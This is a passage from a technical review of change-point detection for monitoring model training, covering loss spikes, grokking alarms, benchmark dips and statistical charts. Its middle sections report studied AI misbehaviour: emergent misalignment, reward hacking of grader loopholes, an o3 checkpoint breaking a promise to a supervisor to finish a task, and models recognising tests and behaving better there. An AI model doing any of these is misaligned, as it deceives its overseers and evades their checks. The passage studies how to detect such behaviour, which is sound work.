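The alarm sounds when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level. Xu defines grokking as the first of three consecutive tests with at least 98% accuracy on unseen data. The two tasks were SCAN, which involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and Dyck, which involves tracking how deeply brackets are nested.

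On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm preceded grokking in 11 of them, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and never sounded in the other. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and the run-by-run results show that the alarm preceded grokking in all 15, by 200 to 65,000 steps. The lead ranged from 17% to 98% of the time to grokking.

These lead times are long mainly because grokking came late. On SCAN, the alarm always sounded between steps 700 and 3,000, but grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Runs that differed only in their seed show that the alarm indicates little about when grokking will come.

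| Task and learning rate | Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| | 200 | 4,400 |
| | 200 | 7,500 |

Xu also fits a power law to the lead on SCAN, but the fit is no evidence that the alarm contains information about when grokking will happen. In the fit, the lead grows as the grokking time to the power 1.18, with an R² of 0.990, and Xu treats an exponent above one as a general property of grokking. Because the lead is the grokking time minus the alarm time, it is bound to be closely related to the grokking time. If the alarm had sounded at step 1,000 in each of the same 11 runs, the fitted exponent would have been 1.21 and the R² 0.985.

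Runs that never grok are a harder test of the alarm. Networks trained without weight decay did not grok in these experiments, and in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic the defect in such networks still grew 30- to 50-fold. That is well above the tenfold rise the alarm rule requires, so only the rule's fixed minimum of 20 can prevent a false alarm. The run-by-run results for SCAN and Dyck omit the one run on each task that had weight decay but failed to grok, although those two runs could have shown whether the alarm also goes off when no grokking follows. The direction of the defect was a more specific sign on Dyck. Just before grokking, it aligned two to three times as strongly with the directions in which the network was learning as with random directions, and this did not happen without weight decay.

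Some evidence suggests that the defect helps cause grokking. Suppressing the related part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Amplifying the defect had no effect on modular arithmetic, but it shortened the time to grokking on Dyck from 2,900 steps to about 1,500. On SCAN, Xu reports that mild amplification gave a 32% speed-up over the fastest normal run, but the reported step counts (8,500 and 9,500) give 11%.

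A later paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), reports a clearer contrast. Its signal is a change in the gap between the few dominant directions and the rest, measured from the singular values of the most recent 10 to 30 weight updates. Such changes came before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, and appeared in only one of 24 runs without it. But weight decay changes the updates directly as well as making grokking possible, so the signal could reflect the weight decay rather than the approach of grokking. Runs with weight decay but too little data to grok would separate the two explanations.

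### Warnings of loss spikes

Karlov and Kravatskiy trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and tried to predict sudden jumps in the loss. They set their thresholds on one group of runs, tested them on another, and counted false alarms.

The main measure is the estimated dimension of the recent loss curve, and a low value triggers a warning. The program cuts a window of 500 losses into overlapping pieces of 20, treats each piece as a point in space, and measures how fast the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie on a curve and quadruples it if they lie on a surface.

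The simpler rival is roughness:

roughness = (standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in log loss) / (standard deviation of log loss)

For a stationary series with a correlation of ρ between successive values, the roughness equals √(2(1 − ρ)). The low roughness that triggers the warning therefore means high autocorrelation, one of the two classic signs of critical slowing down. But a steady trend within the window also lowers the roughness.

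| Measure | Spikes detected in advance | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the loss | 23 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Lowest recent loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Dimension of the loss | 22 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Spectral entropy of the loss | 21 of 23 | 2.02 |
| Largest recent weight update | 15 of 23 | 2.34 |

The false-alarm rates are similar because every threshold had to stay within two false alarms per 10,000 updates on the first group of runs. A difference of one spike does not show that roughness is better than the more complicated dimension estimate, but it gives no reason to prefer the dimension estimate. The lowest recent loss did just as well, so in these networks a monitor may only need to recognise the stage of training at which spikes occur.

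A warning counted as correct if it came in the 500 updates before a spike began. A warning 450 updates ahead therefore scored the same as one just before the spike, while one 600 updates ahead counted as a false alarm. Random warnings at this rate would have preceded about three of the 23 spikes, so the rules did far better than chance. The reported rates imply about 94,000 scored updates and 23 false alarms for the roughness rule, so about half of its warnings were right.

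A rate of 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps gives 244 over a million steps, or one every 4,100 steps. At the pace of the run by Donaghy and colleagues, that is one every 32 hours. The share of warnings that would be correct depends on how common spikes are. *K2-Horizon* had 40 rollbacks past the latest checkpoint in 450,000 steps. If serious spikes came at that rate and the rule caught every one, about 27% of its warnings would be correct. That is too few to justify stopping a run each time, but it may be enough for a mild response, such as slightly lowering the learning rate for the next 500 steps.

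It is also unclear whether the rule would work on a large language model. Karlov and Kravatskiy counted a spike only if the loss rose at least tenfold. The *K2-Horizon* jump from 0.9 to 18 would qualify, but the one from 0.89 to 1.07 would not. The spikes in their networks are also slingshots, which other researchers had already described in small networks that grok.

### Detecting frozen layers

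Karlov and Kravatskiy tested whether the dimension estimate could detect a change that had already happened. They froze layers, pruned weights and cut the learning rate in a small image classifier, monitoring only the overall weight norm. Their method raised an alarm when the median dimension of the latest two windows fell more than 8.83% below that of the previous three.

With the change at a fixed step, the dimension rule detected 27 of 28 strong interventions without a false alarm. A plain average of the absolute per-step change in the weight norm did equally well, and its median detection time, pooled across all three kinds of intervention, was half as long. When the timing of the change varied, this averaging rule detected every one without a false alarm, while the dimension rule missed some and raised alarms in runs where nothing had changed.

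This makes sense because the program rescales each window to a standard deviation of one before it estimates the dimension. The rescaling removes the size of the movements, which freezing layers or cutting the learning rate changes most directly. On a larger network, ResNet-18, the dimension rule detected every freeze with the same threshold but missed the pruning and the learning-rate cuts. A fall in dimension also does not show what happened inside the network, since freezing and pruning both lowered the estimate even though freezing concentrated the weight updates in fewer directions and pruning spread them over more.

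## Can these methods detect a change in a model's behaviour during training?

A whole training run may yield only a few dozen scores per behavioural test, and these scores vary from one checkpoint to the next even when nothing important has changed.

### What one bad score can show

The 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model's scores dropped briefly 20,000 steps into the first stage of mid-training, by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and 15 on GSM8K, with no loss spike. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop. The 375-billion-parameter model had similar but milder dips in its last mid-training stage, on a reasoning test and a set of short programming tasks.

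Ordinary noise is far too small to explain these drops. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested a 13-billion-parameter model at checkpoints up to about a thousand steps apart. Over the last fifth of training, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.5 points on mathematical reasoning, 2.1 on exam questions and 2.9 on other multiple-choice questions. If similar noise applied to the *K2-Horizon* tests, the drops would be about 13 standard deviations on MMLU-Pro and 30 on GSM8K.

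A monitor could therefore detect that something had changed at that checkpoint, but not identify what it was. Rerunning the test on the same saved weights would reveal a faulty test run, and reading the answers would show whether the model had only switched to a format that the scoring program could not read.

The length of the dip is just as uncertain. Evaluations were 5,000 steps apart, so it could have lasted anywhere from a few steps to almost 10,000. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and testing the 19 checkpoints between each pair of evaluations could have narrowed this range, but the team later deleted most of them. When a score looks wrong, the most useful automatic response is to keep the neighbouring checkpoints. Rewinding this run would have been a mistake, since the model recovered by itself.

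In a standard CUSUM, such a fall of 13 standard deviations would add 12.5 to the lower sum, which would then take 25 normal readings to return to zero. The whole stage had only 11 evaluations, over 55,000 steps. Capping how much one reading can add avoids this problem, but the alarm then can't go off until there is a second bad reading.

When differences are smaller, a single checkpoint can even give the wrong sign. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies whether briefly training a model on artificial data before normal pre-training helps it. In one comparison at 500 million parameters, the model given this extra training was 2.93 points ahead on BLiMP, a grammar test, at one checkpoint, but 0.28 points behind when averaged over six checkpoints. Across 12 such comparisons, averaging over checkpoints reversed the sign of the BLiMP result in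 five or six, but never reversed the average result on the other tasks.

Each benchmark therefore needs its own noise estimate, and one run may be enough to estimate it. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between a run's final checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. The R² was 0.82 for runs with different initial weights and 0.86 for runs with different data orders.

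Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints also reduces the noise. When Nishida and colleagues did this, the standard deviation of the overall score fell from 0.6 points to 0.4. But averaging five checkpoints would turn a one-checkpoint drop of 28 points into a drop of roughly 6 points that lasts for five readings.

### A chart for an unwanted behaviour

Many behaviours that worry a team are yes-or-no events. For example, a model either lies in a test conversation or it does not. Suppose the share of bad responses rises from 1% to 5%, and the team collects 200 responses at each checkpoint. In a CUSUM for this rise, each bad response adds log(0.05/0.01) = 1.609 and each good one adds log(0.95/0.99) = −0.041. If K of the 200 responses are bad, the checkpoint contributes

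ℓ = 1.609 K − 0.041 (200 − K) = 1.651 K − 8.25

When the rise occurs, the average of K goes from 2 to 10 and the average contribution goes from about −4.9 to +8.3. The contribution is zero at five bad responses, or 2.5%, so the chart would usually fail to detect a lasting rise to 2%.

By Lorden's argument, a threshold of log 1,000 = 6.9 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 evaluations before a false alarm. The actual average is about 18,000, because it takes ten bad responses at one checkpoint to push the sum from zero past the threshold in one step. After the rise, the chart raises an alarm at the next evaluation 55% of the time and within two evaluations 91% of the time.

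With evaluations 5,000 steps apart, the average delay is about 5,300 steps, including 2,500 spent waiting for the next evaluation. Testing every 250 steps would cut the delay to about 265 steps but require 20 times as many responses. For a behaviour this common, checkpoint spacing therefore matters much more than the choice of statistic.

Rarer behaviours are much harder to detect. The table keeps the threshold at 6.9 and the sample at 200 responses.

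| Rise in bad responses | Average contribution before | Average contribution after | Evaluations until alarm | Delay with 5,000-step spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | −4.9 | +8.3 | 1.6 | 5,300 steps |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | −0.48 | +0.81 | 9.4 | 44,000 steps |
| 0.01% to 0.05% | −0.048 | +0.081 | About 80 | About 400,000 steps |

The delay in the last row is longer than either pre-training phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* model. Collecting ten times as many responses would bring the delay in the middle row close to that in the top row. Prompts chosen to provoke the behaviour would also shorten the delay, by raising both rates.

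Monitoring many behaviours at once adds less delay. For 100 behaviours, keeping the guarantee of 1,000 evaluations for the whole set raises the threshold to 11.5. The average wait then grows from 1.6 to 2.0 evaluations for the rise to 5%, and from 9.4 to about 15 for the rise to 0.5%.

All these figures assume that the underlying rate stays constant between changes, which the noise in benchmark scores makes doubtful. If the true rate still averaged 1% but varied from checkpoint to checkpoint, following an exponential distribution, false alarms would come about every 50 evaluations instead of every 18,000. A team should check how much the rate varied across earlier checkpoints before trusting a threshold based on sampling error alone.

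### Comparing everything the model writes

A chart like this requires someone to name the behaviour in advance. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a four-step method for looking for any change in what a model writes.

1. Choose a prompt and sample many responses from each checkpoint.
2. For each candidate time, pool the L checkpoints before it and the L checkpoints after it.
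3. Measure how different the two pools of responses are.
4. Find the times at which this dissimilarity peaks.

Their preferred measure is

D = ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)), summed over all possible responses x

where p(x) is the average probability of response x before the candidate time and q(x) the average afterwards. D is 0 when the two sides are identical and 1 when they have no responses in common. The sum covers far too many responses to calculate in full, so the program estimates it from the samples, using the probability that each checkpoint gives to each sampled response. Nobody has to decide which responses are good.

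Arnold and colleagues applied the method to public checkpoints of Pythia models, taken every 1,000 steps. The largest peak came at the start of training. With L = 6, another appeared around step 80,000, at about the same time as a rapid change in the weights of one layer. With L = 1 and very short prompts, such as a single question mark, there were peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each of these, the output changed sharply at one checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been. They confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints on either side, and concluded that these peaks were outliers and not transitions between lasting phases. The same comparison could show whether a model whose benchmark score dipped and recovered had also returned to its earlier behaviour.

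A larger L averages out such outliers but delays detection. A live monitor with L = 6 must wait for six checkpoints after the change, which is 6,000 steps at the Pythia spacing, or 30,000 if evaluations are 5,000 steps apart. Some candidate time always has the highest score, as with the seismologists' AIC picker, so a peak is evidence of a transition only if it is higher than ordinary learning produces. The paper doesn't set a threshold for this.

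The measure also gives most weight to common changes, whether or not they matter. Suppose the share of short answers rises from 20% to 60% while the share of harmful answers rises from 1% to 5%, and harm is unrelated to length. D for these two properties alone is 0.177. Arnold and Lörch later extended the approach to calculate how much of a peak a plain-English property explains. One way is to have a judge label each response, compute D from the labels alone, and divide by the full value.

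| What the judge labels | D | Share of the full change |
|---|---|---|
| Length and harm | 0.177 | 100% |
| Length only | 0.167 | 94% |
| Harm only | 0.014 | 8% |

Replacing responses with labels cannot increase D, so each property's share lies between 0 and 100%, but the shares of different properties need not add up to 100%. Here length would account for almost all of the peak, and an engineer who looked only at the peak's date would not learn that harmful answers had become five times as common.

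### Emergent misalignment and its disputed transition

In the best-known example of emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions. Matched controls did not show this effect. It attracted interest as a change-point problem when Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced it by training one very small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a frozen model. They reported a sharp transition, with a peak in the gradient norm and a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights. If these signals reliably accompanied the change in behaviour, a team could monitor them at every training step without testing the model.

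Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the sequence starting with safe advice. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions. A response counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

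The risky advice produced broad misalignment. Just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to cure it, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This was partly an effect of answer length, because the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

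The internal signals did not match the behaviour. The gradient norm had one isolated spike near step 200, which they consider spurious, and jumped near steps 700 and 1,400, when they switched the training data. To measure turns in the adapter's path, they compared its position v(t) with its positions five steps earlier and later:

c(t) = cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t)

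This measure is −1 for a straight path and +1 for a complete reversal. It also rose suddenly near step 200 in the first round. The later rounds had no comparable spike, only waves that grew larger whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

This is good evidence that neither signal can replace a behavioural test, but weaker evidence that no internal transition exists. Rao and colleagues used one base model and mostly one dataset. To argue that the turn near step 200 did not match the behaviour, they also compared the path of the single small adapter with misalignment scores from a setup with much larger adapters. The behavioural scores are coarse too, because they are based on eight questions. If a model starts answering one of them badly every time, the misalignment rate rises by 12.5 points.

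*Emergent Misalignment*, which tested a 7-billion-parameter model at every fine-tuning checkpoint, describes a more gradual process. On medical data, made-up facts became common about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour appeared. On mathematical data, made-up facts also increased, but malicious behaviour never appeared. An alarm triggered by made-up facts would therefore have given useful warning of malicious behaviour on the medical data but a false alarm on the mathematical data.

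### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, which an automatic grader scores. Reward hacking occurs when the model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the grader instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning is better suited to monitoring than pre-training because every step produces new samples of the model's behaviour.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. The runs produced more than 19.3 million responses over about 75,000 steps, or roughly 257 per step, and a detector labelled each response as hacking or not. If the responses in each step were independent, the chart above would detect a rise in the hacking rate from 1% to 5% within a step or two. Responses to the same problem are not fully independent, so the real delay would be longer. The chart would also miss any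 hack that the detector did not recognise.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses hack. This definition is clear enough for comparing runs, but an alarm based on it would come late. The onset varied widely between runs with the same settings. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others, the average error was 24%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had an error of 11%. It gives each programming problem its own probabilities of a correct, hacking or other response, and learns how each batch of responses changes them. Such a forecast can help a team choose safer settings, but each run still needs monitoring because the onset varies so much.

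Many changes lack such a clear date. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied graders that are themselves language models. They gave the grader a known bias by adding 0.5 to the score of any response with a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. They then tracked two smoothed signals:

- the average gap between the biased score and the score without the bonus
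- the share of high-scoring responses that used the shortcut.

The onset is the first step at which both signals exceed their thresholds. The calculation was repeated with 12 pairs of thresholds. The most common result gave the date, and the earliest and latest gave an interval, which is a sensible way to date a gradual change. For a bias towards self-praise, the date was step 478, with an interval from 478 to 492. For a bias towards a particular format, the date was step 301, with an interval from 301 to 443. That format was harder for the model to produce, so the hacking spread more slowly.

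The agreement between the two signals is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measure how common the shortcut is. The gap in scores is half the share of all responses that earned the bonus. An ordinary run also has no unbiased score to compare with. For such runs, Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for the onset using only the logged prompts, responses and scores.

### Reward-seeking across one run

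A model can also become reward-seeking without visibly hacking anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper studies four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

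An ordinary test cannot show whether a model follows the grader or its developers, because both kinds of model behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the copies broke it at the earliest and latest checkpoints.

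| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 responses, so sampling error cannot explain the growth in the gap. A second experiment used harmless choices of coding style and all four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the grader's influence grew only because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but smaller and less certain on two of the other tests. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

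Four checkpoints are enough to show a trend but not to date a change. A change-point method could only place the change in one of the three gaps between them, and could not distinguish a jump from a steady rise. Measuring more checkpoints would take a lot of compute, since the coding-style experiment needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, with each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. A team could first run a less compute-intensive test to choose which checkpoints to measure this way.

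### Behaviour that the test does not elicit

A statistic can detect a change only in behaviour that the underlying test elicits. Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment, although the same training had made the model give harmful answers to harmless questions. A CUSUM of the StrongREJECT score could therefore have missed the change.

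Models can also recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model identified a stated conflict between users and the grader as a test, and sided with the users for that reason. If a model learned to do this partway through training, its rate of bad responses could fall at that point. A change-point method would correctly date the fall, which would look like an improvement even if the model behaved no better outside tests.

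## Which methods hold up best when their assumptions fail?

Training will break at least one assumption of almost any change-point method, so it matters how badly the method then performs. A method holds up well if its false alarms and detection delay grow slowly as the violation gets worse, and if its output still means what it should. An autocorrelation of only 0.1 can make a CUSUM's false alarms about nine times as frequent. The output of a least-squares search can become misleading, since on a slow, steady decline it returns about 20 precisely dated breaks even though there was no abrupt change.

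### A decline with a known date

Testing a detector properly requires runs in which the time of the change is known. For *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Nilotpal Kakati created such runs by training small encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Three known factors determined each synthetic image: two coordinates for the shape of a pattern, and an energy that mainly set its brightness. The encoders were trained without labels to give similar features to two images with the same shape and energy, while a second loss term kept the features spread out.

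At each checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and fitted a linear formula to predict the three factors from its features. The encoder's readability is the average R² of these predictions on new images. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Across the 28 declining runs used to test the alarms, the median peak was 0.97 and the median final value was 0.77.

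The loss kept falling during the decline. Eight of the eleven signals that need no labels gave the declining runs better scores than the healthy ones at every checkpoint after the decline began. The checkpoint with the lowest loss always came at or after the onset, and choosing it lowered readability by a median of 0.21, the same as taking the last checkpoint.

In 55 of the 56 declines found across all the experiments, the encoder lost almost the same combination of the three factors, while other combinations stayed readable. This may explain why the signals did so poorly. Several of them measure how evenly the features spread over their possible directions, and the spread can become more even while one piece of information becomes harder to read.

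### Three charts on 27 series

Kakati ran CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley on the eleven signals and their variants, 27 series in all. The thresholds came from four control runs for each of two network designs. The controls used images with a different distribution of shapes, on which the encoders did not decline. An alarm sounded when a chart exceeded 1.1 times the highest value it had reached on any control, and it counted as timely within ten epochs of the onset, on either side. (An epoch here is 500 training steps.)

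One version of the test standardised each run against its own epochs 30 to 60, although 7 of the 26 scored declines began in that period. The other compared each run with the controls:

z(e) = (d(e) − r(e)) / s

Here d(e) is the change in the signal over the ten epochs up to epoch e, r(e) is the median change in the controls over the same epochs, and s is their usual spread. The table gives the best results for ordinary signals, chosen after the results were known, and the result for one special signal.

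| Signal | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Alarms in 13 runs without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg, the part of the loss that spreads out the features | 9 | 2 |
| α-ReQ, how quickly the feature spectrum falls off | 9 | 5 |
| TwoNN, the estimated number of feature dimensions | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| LiDAR with privileged groups | 23–25 | 0 or 1 |

Alarms based on the training loss were timely for at most four declines. The highest count for any series, nine, is a weak result because it is the best of 162 combinations of series, chart and version. Raising one alarm at a random checkpoint in every run would have been timely for about three to six declines.

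LiDAR measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread over the feature directions. Normally the images in each group share a shape and an energy, as the training pairs do. Kakati first built groups by mistake that shared an energy but had different shapes. The groups then differed mainly in energy, so the largest direction followed energy. When energy became harder to read, that direction weakened and the score rose.

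With the control-run baseline, CUSUM and EWMA on this signal caught 23 to 25 of the declines. The same charts on LiDAR with ordinary groups caught at most one, so changing the signal mattered far more than changing the chart. But building the special groups requires knowing which factor is energy and holding it fixed, and nobody can do that in a real run when the lost information is unknown. The score also rose during the decline. LiDAR's users would read that rise as progress, and an alarm set only for falls would have missed the decline.

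A team that cares about a particular ability can still apply this lesson by building a test that depends on that ability before comparing detectors. The study offers no solution for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Its evidence about the charts is more limited. A healthy run that behaved like the four controls would exceed all of them about one time in five, or somewhat less often with the 10% margin, so two false alarms in 13 runs are about what this rule should produce. Lowering the chance of a false alarm to 1% without a margin would take 99 controls. One false alarm in 13 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 36%.

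The study's version of Page–Hinkley is also a poor test of that method. It uses one running sum for both directions and subtracts 0.5 at every checkpoint, so the statistic reaches about 14 over a 300-epoch run even if the input is always zero. The threshold has to be above that level, which makes the chart insensitive.

Kakati chose the rule for dating onsets after looking at most of the runs, and designed the control-run comparison after seeing the first results. All the runs used one image generator, small encoders and a simplified training recipe. The results show that standard charts on standard signals can miss a large, lasting decline, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

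### Limiting the effect of one observation

Newer methods make fewer assumptions than these charts. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, start from the penalised search that PELT also solves and replace the squared error with a capped version, the biweight loss:

cost of x(t) = min( (x(t) − m)², K² )

where m is the level of the segment and K sets the cap. They prove that without some cap, one sufficiently extreme value always gets a segment of its own. With a cap, removing a break raises the cost of each of the segment's observations by at most K² and saves the penalty β. A segment must therefore be longer than β/K².

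With K at three standard deviations and the BIC penalty of 26 for 450,000 steps, this minimum is three steps. A spike that returns to its old level needs two breaks, so it must last at least six. Many of the loss episodes in *K2-Horizon* were shorter than that, and the method would ignore them. It would even ignore the 151-step episode if those losses were too scattered for many of them to lie within three standard deviations of a common level, because it would then treat them all as outliers. The method is therefore suited to finding lasting shifts behind the spikes, and a team would still need a separate spike detector.

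Fearnhead and Rigaill also prove that the method finds the right number of changes in a long enough record, even if the noise has infinite variance. The proof assumes independent noise, a constant level in each segment, and a number of changes that stays fixed as the record grows. On measurements from a borehole, they had to raise the penalty from about 17 to 70 times the noise variance to allow for autocorrelation. With K at two standard deviations, a segment then needed at least 18 observations, and the method detected changes 21 to 40 observations late. It also performed poorly in one simulation whose segments were only slightly longer than the minimum.

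Processing a million observations containing no change took about four seconds on a laptop, so speed is not an obstacle. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) uses the same capped loss in an online detector.

Bayesian online detection has a similar weakness, because a single outlier can look like the start of a new run. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) introduced the first robust version, but that version needed slow approximations at every step. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) introduced an exact update that runs about ten times faster. The update gives extreme observations less weight when estimating the current run's parameters. The table gives averages over ten simulated series, each with 600 observations, six changes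 and 2% outliers.

| | Robust | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported changes that were real | 91% | 60% |
| Share of real changes found | 88% | 83% |
| Average delay, in observations | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The difference in delay is small compared with how much the delay varies between series. Altamirano and colleagues prove that no single outlier can change the estimated parameters by more than a fixed amount, but this does not limit false alarms. The method keeps the standard version's other assumptions, so it would still split a falling loss into short runs. The experiments used the complete record to set one constant. A live monitor would not have that record, although the results were not very sensitive to the constant.

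### Cancelling autocorrelation

Tests for a shift in correlated data usually divide by an estimate of the variance factor described earlier. The estimate depends on a tuning choice, and the shift itself can distort it. A self-normalised test avoids estimating the factor. In the version that Zhao, Jiang and Shao (2021), in *Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization*, use, the statistic for a change after observation k is

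T(k) = D(k)² / V(k)
D(k) = k(n − k)/n^(3/2) × (average up to k − average after k)

V(k) adds up squared differences of the same kind, calculated within each side of k. Autocorrelation multiplies the typical size of D² and V by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. In a long record, the critical values therefore do not depend on the autocorrelation if correlations fade fast enough. *Rank-based change-point analysis for long-range dependent time series* (2020) describes extensions to long-memory processes, whose correlations fade too slowly to meet this condition.

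When a record contains several changes, those not being tested inflate V and the test loses power. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate T(k) over many windows around each k, so that some window contains only one change. They prove that this finds the right number of changes if every regime is stationary and longer than the smallest window. They set that window to 5–15% of the record. Even 5% is 22,500 steps in a 450,000-step run, so the method cannot reliably separate changes that are closer together. Its dates are also less precise than least-squares dates. For a one-sigma shift, its guaranteed error grows with √n, which is about 670 steps here, whereas the least-squares error does not depend on the length of the record. A local search around each estimate can recover the lost precision.

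The test partly resists drift. On a straight decline with negligible noise, T(k) never exceeds 30, because the slope inflates V as well as D. The 5% critical value that Shao and Zhang published in 2010 for a single window is about 40, so a steep straight decline would not cause an alarm. However, by inflating V, the decline would also hide real shifts. But training losses usually fall fast and then flatten. If the loss declined in a straight line for the first fifth of the record and then stayed level, T(k) would reach 96 at the bend, which would cause an alarm.

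Changes in the noise level need a further correction. *Inference for modulated stationary processes* (2013) warns that an abrupt change in variance can cause an ordinary CUSUM test to detect a false shift in the mean. It combines self-normalisation with a wild bootstrap to prevent this, which would be useful when engineers change the batch size.

### Using ranks instead of distributions

Conformal test martingales need no description of the noise at all. Each new observation gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of the observations so far that are smaller, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the next step as gambling against that uniform distribution:

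S(n) = S(n − 1) × f(p(n)), with S(0) = 1

where f is any function on [0, 1] that averages one. With f(p) = ½ + p, for example, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.4 and one of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. While the data are exchangeable, the bets are fair. As *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) explains, the chance that the capital ever reaches C is then at most 1/C. An alarm at 20 keeps the probability of any false alarm, over an unlimited run, at or below 5%.

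The guarantee reduces power when the change comes late. With the f above, the capital typically shrinks by about 4.5% per step before the change, so after 1,000 steps without a change the gambler has to multiply it by about e⁴⁵ to recover the starting amount. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In one of their examples, the delay is at least 9% of that time, or at least 9,000 steps for a change at step 100,000.

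They solve the problem by starting a new bet at every step and learning from the data which kind of ranking best reveals the change. For an average run length of γ, the delay then approaches log γ / I, the same rate that Lorden proved for CUSUM with known distributions. In principle, then, not knowing the distributions adds almost no delay if the record before the change is long enough. The proof assumes independent data with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it.

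Raw training losses are not exchangeable, because later losses tend to be lower. In the second phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run, a typical loss at the end would be lower than about 78% of the losses since step 50,000. A conformal martingale would correctly detect that the order of the losses matters, but the engineers already know this. Autocorrelation also breaks exchangeability. Subtracting a forecast from each loss would help, but the guarantee would then depend on the forecast being accurate.

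Gradual change is less of a problem for the method if the data are exchangeable before the change begins. In an example from *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), the martingale detects a steady rise in the share of anomalies from zero to 100% over the second half of 2,000 observations.

### A run-length guarantee without independence

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, drop both independence and a constant distribution. The user first states which processes count as in control. An e-detector is a non-negative statistic M for which, under every one of those processes and for any rule that stops at a time T,

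E[M(T)] ≤ E[T]

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at time T, when M first reaches γ. Then M(T) ≥ γ, so if no change occurs, the average run length is E[T] ≥ E[M(T)] ≥ γ.

One way to build such a statistic is the Shiryaev–Roberts update with a more general factor L(n) in place of the likelihood ratio:

M(n) = L(n) × (M(n − 1) + 1), with M(0) = 0

The factor must average at most one, given the past, whenever the process is in control. To detect a rise in the loss, a team could use

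L(n) = exp( λ(x(n) − m) − λ²s²/2 )

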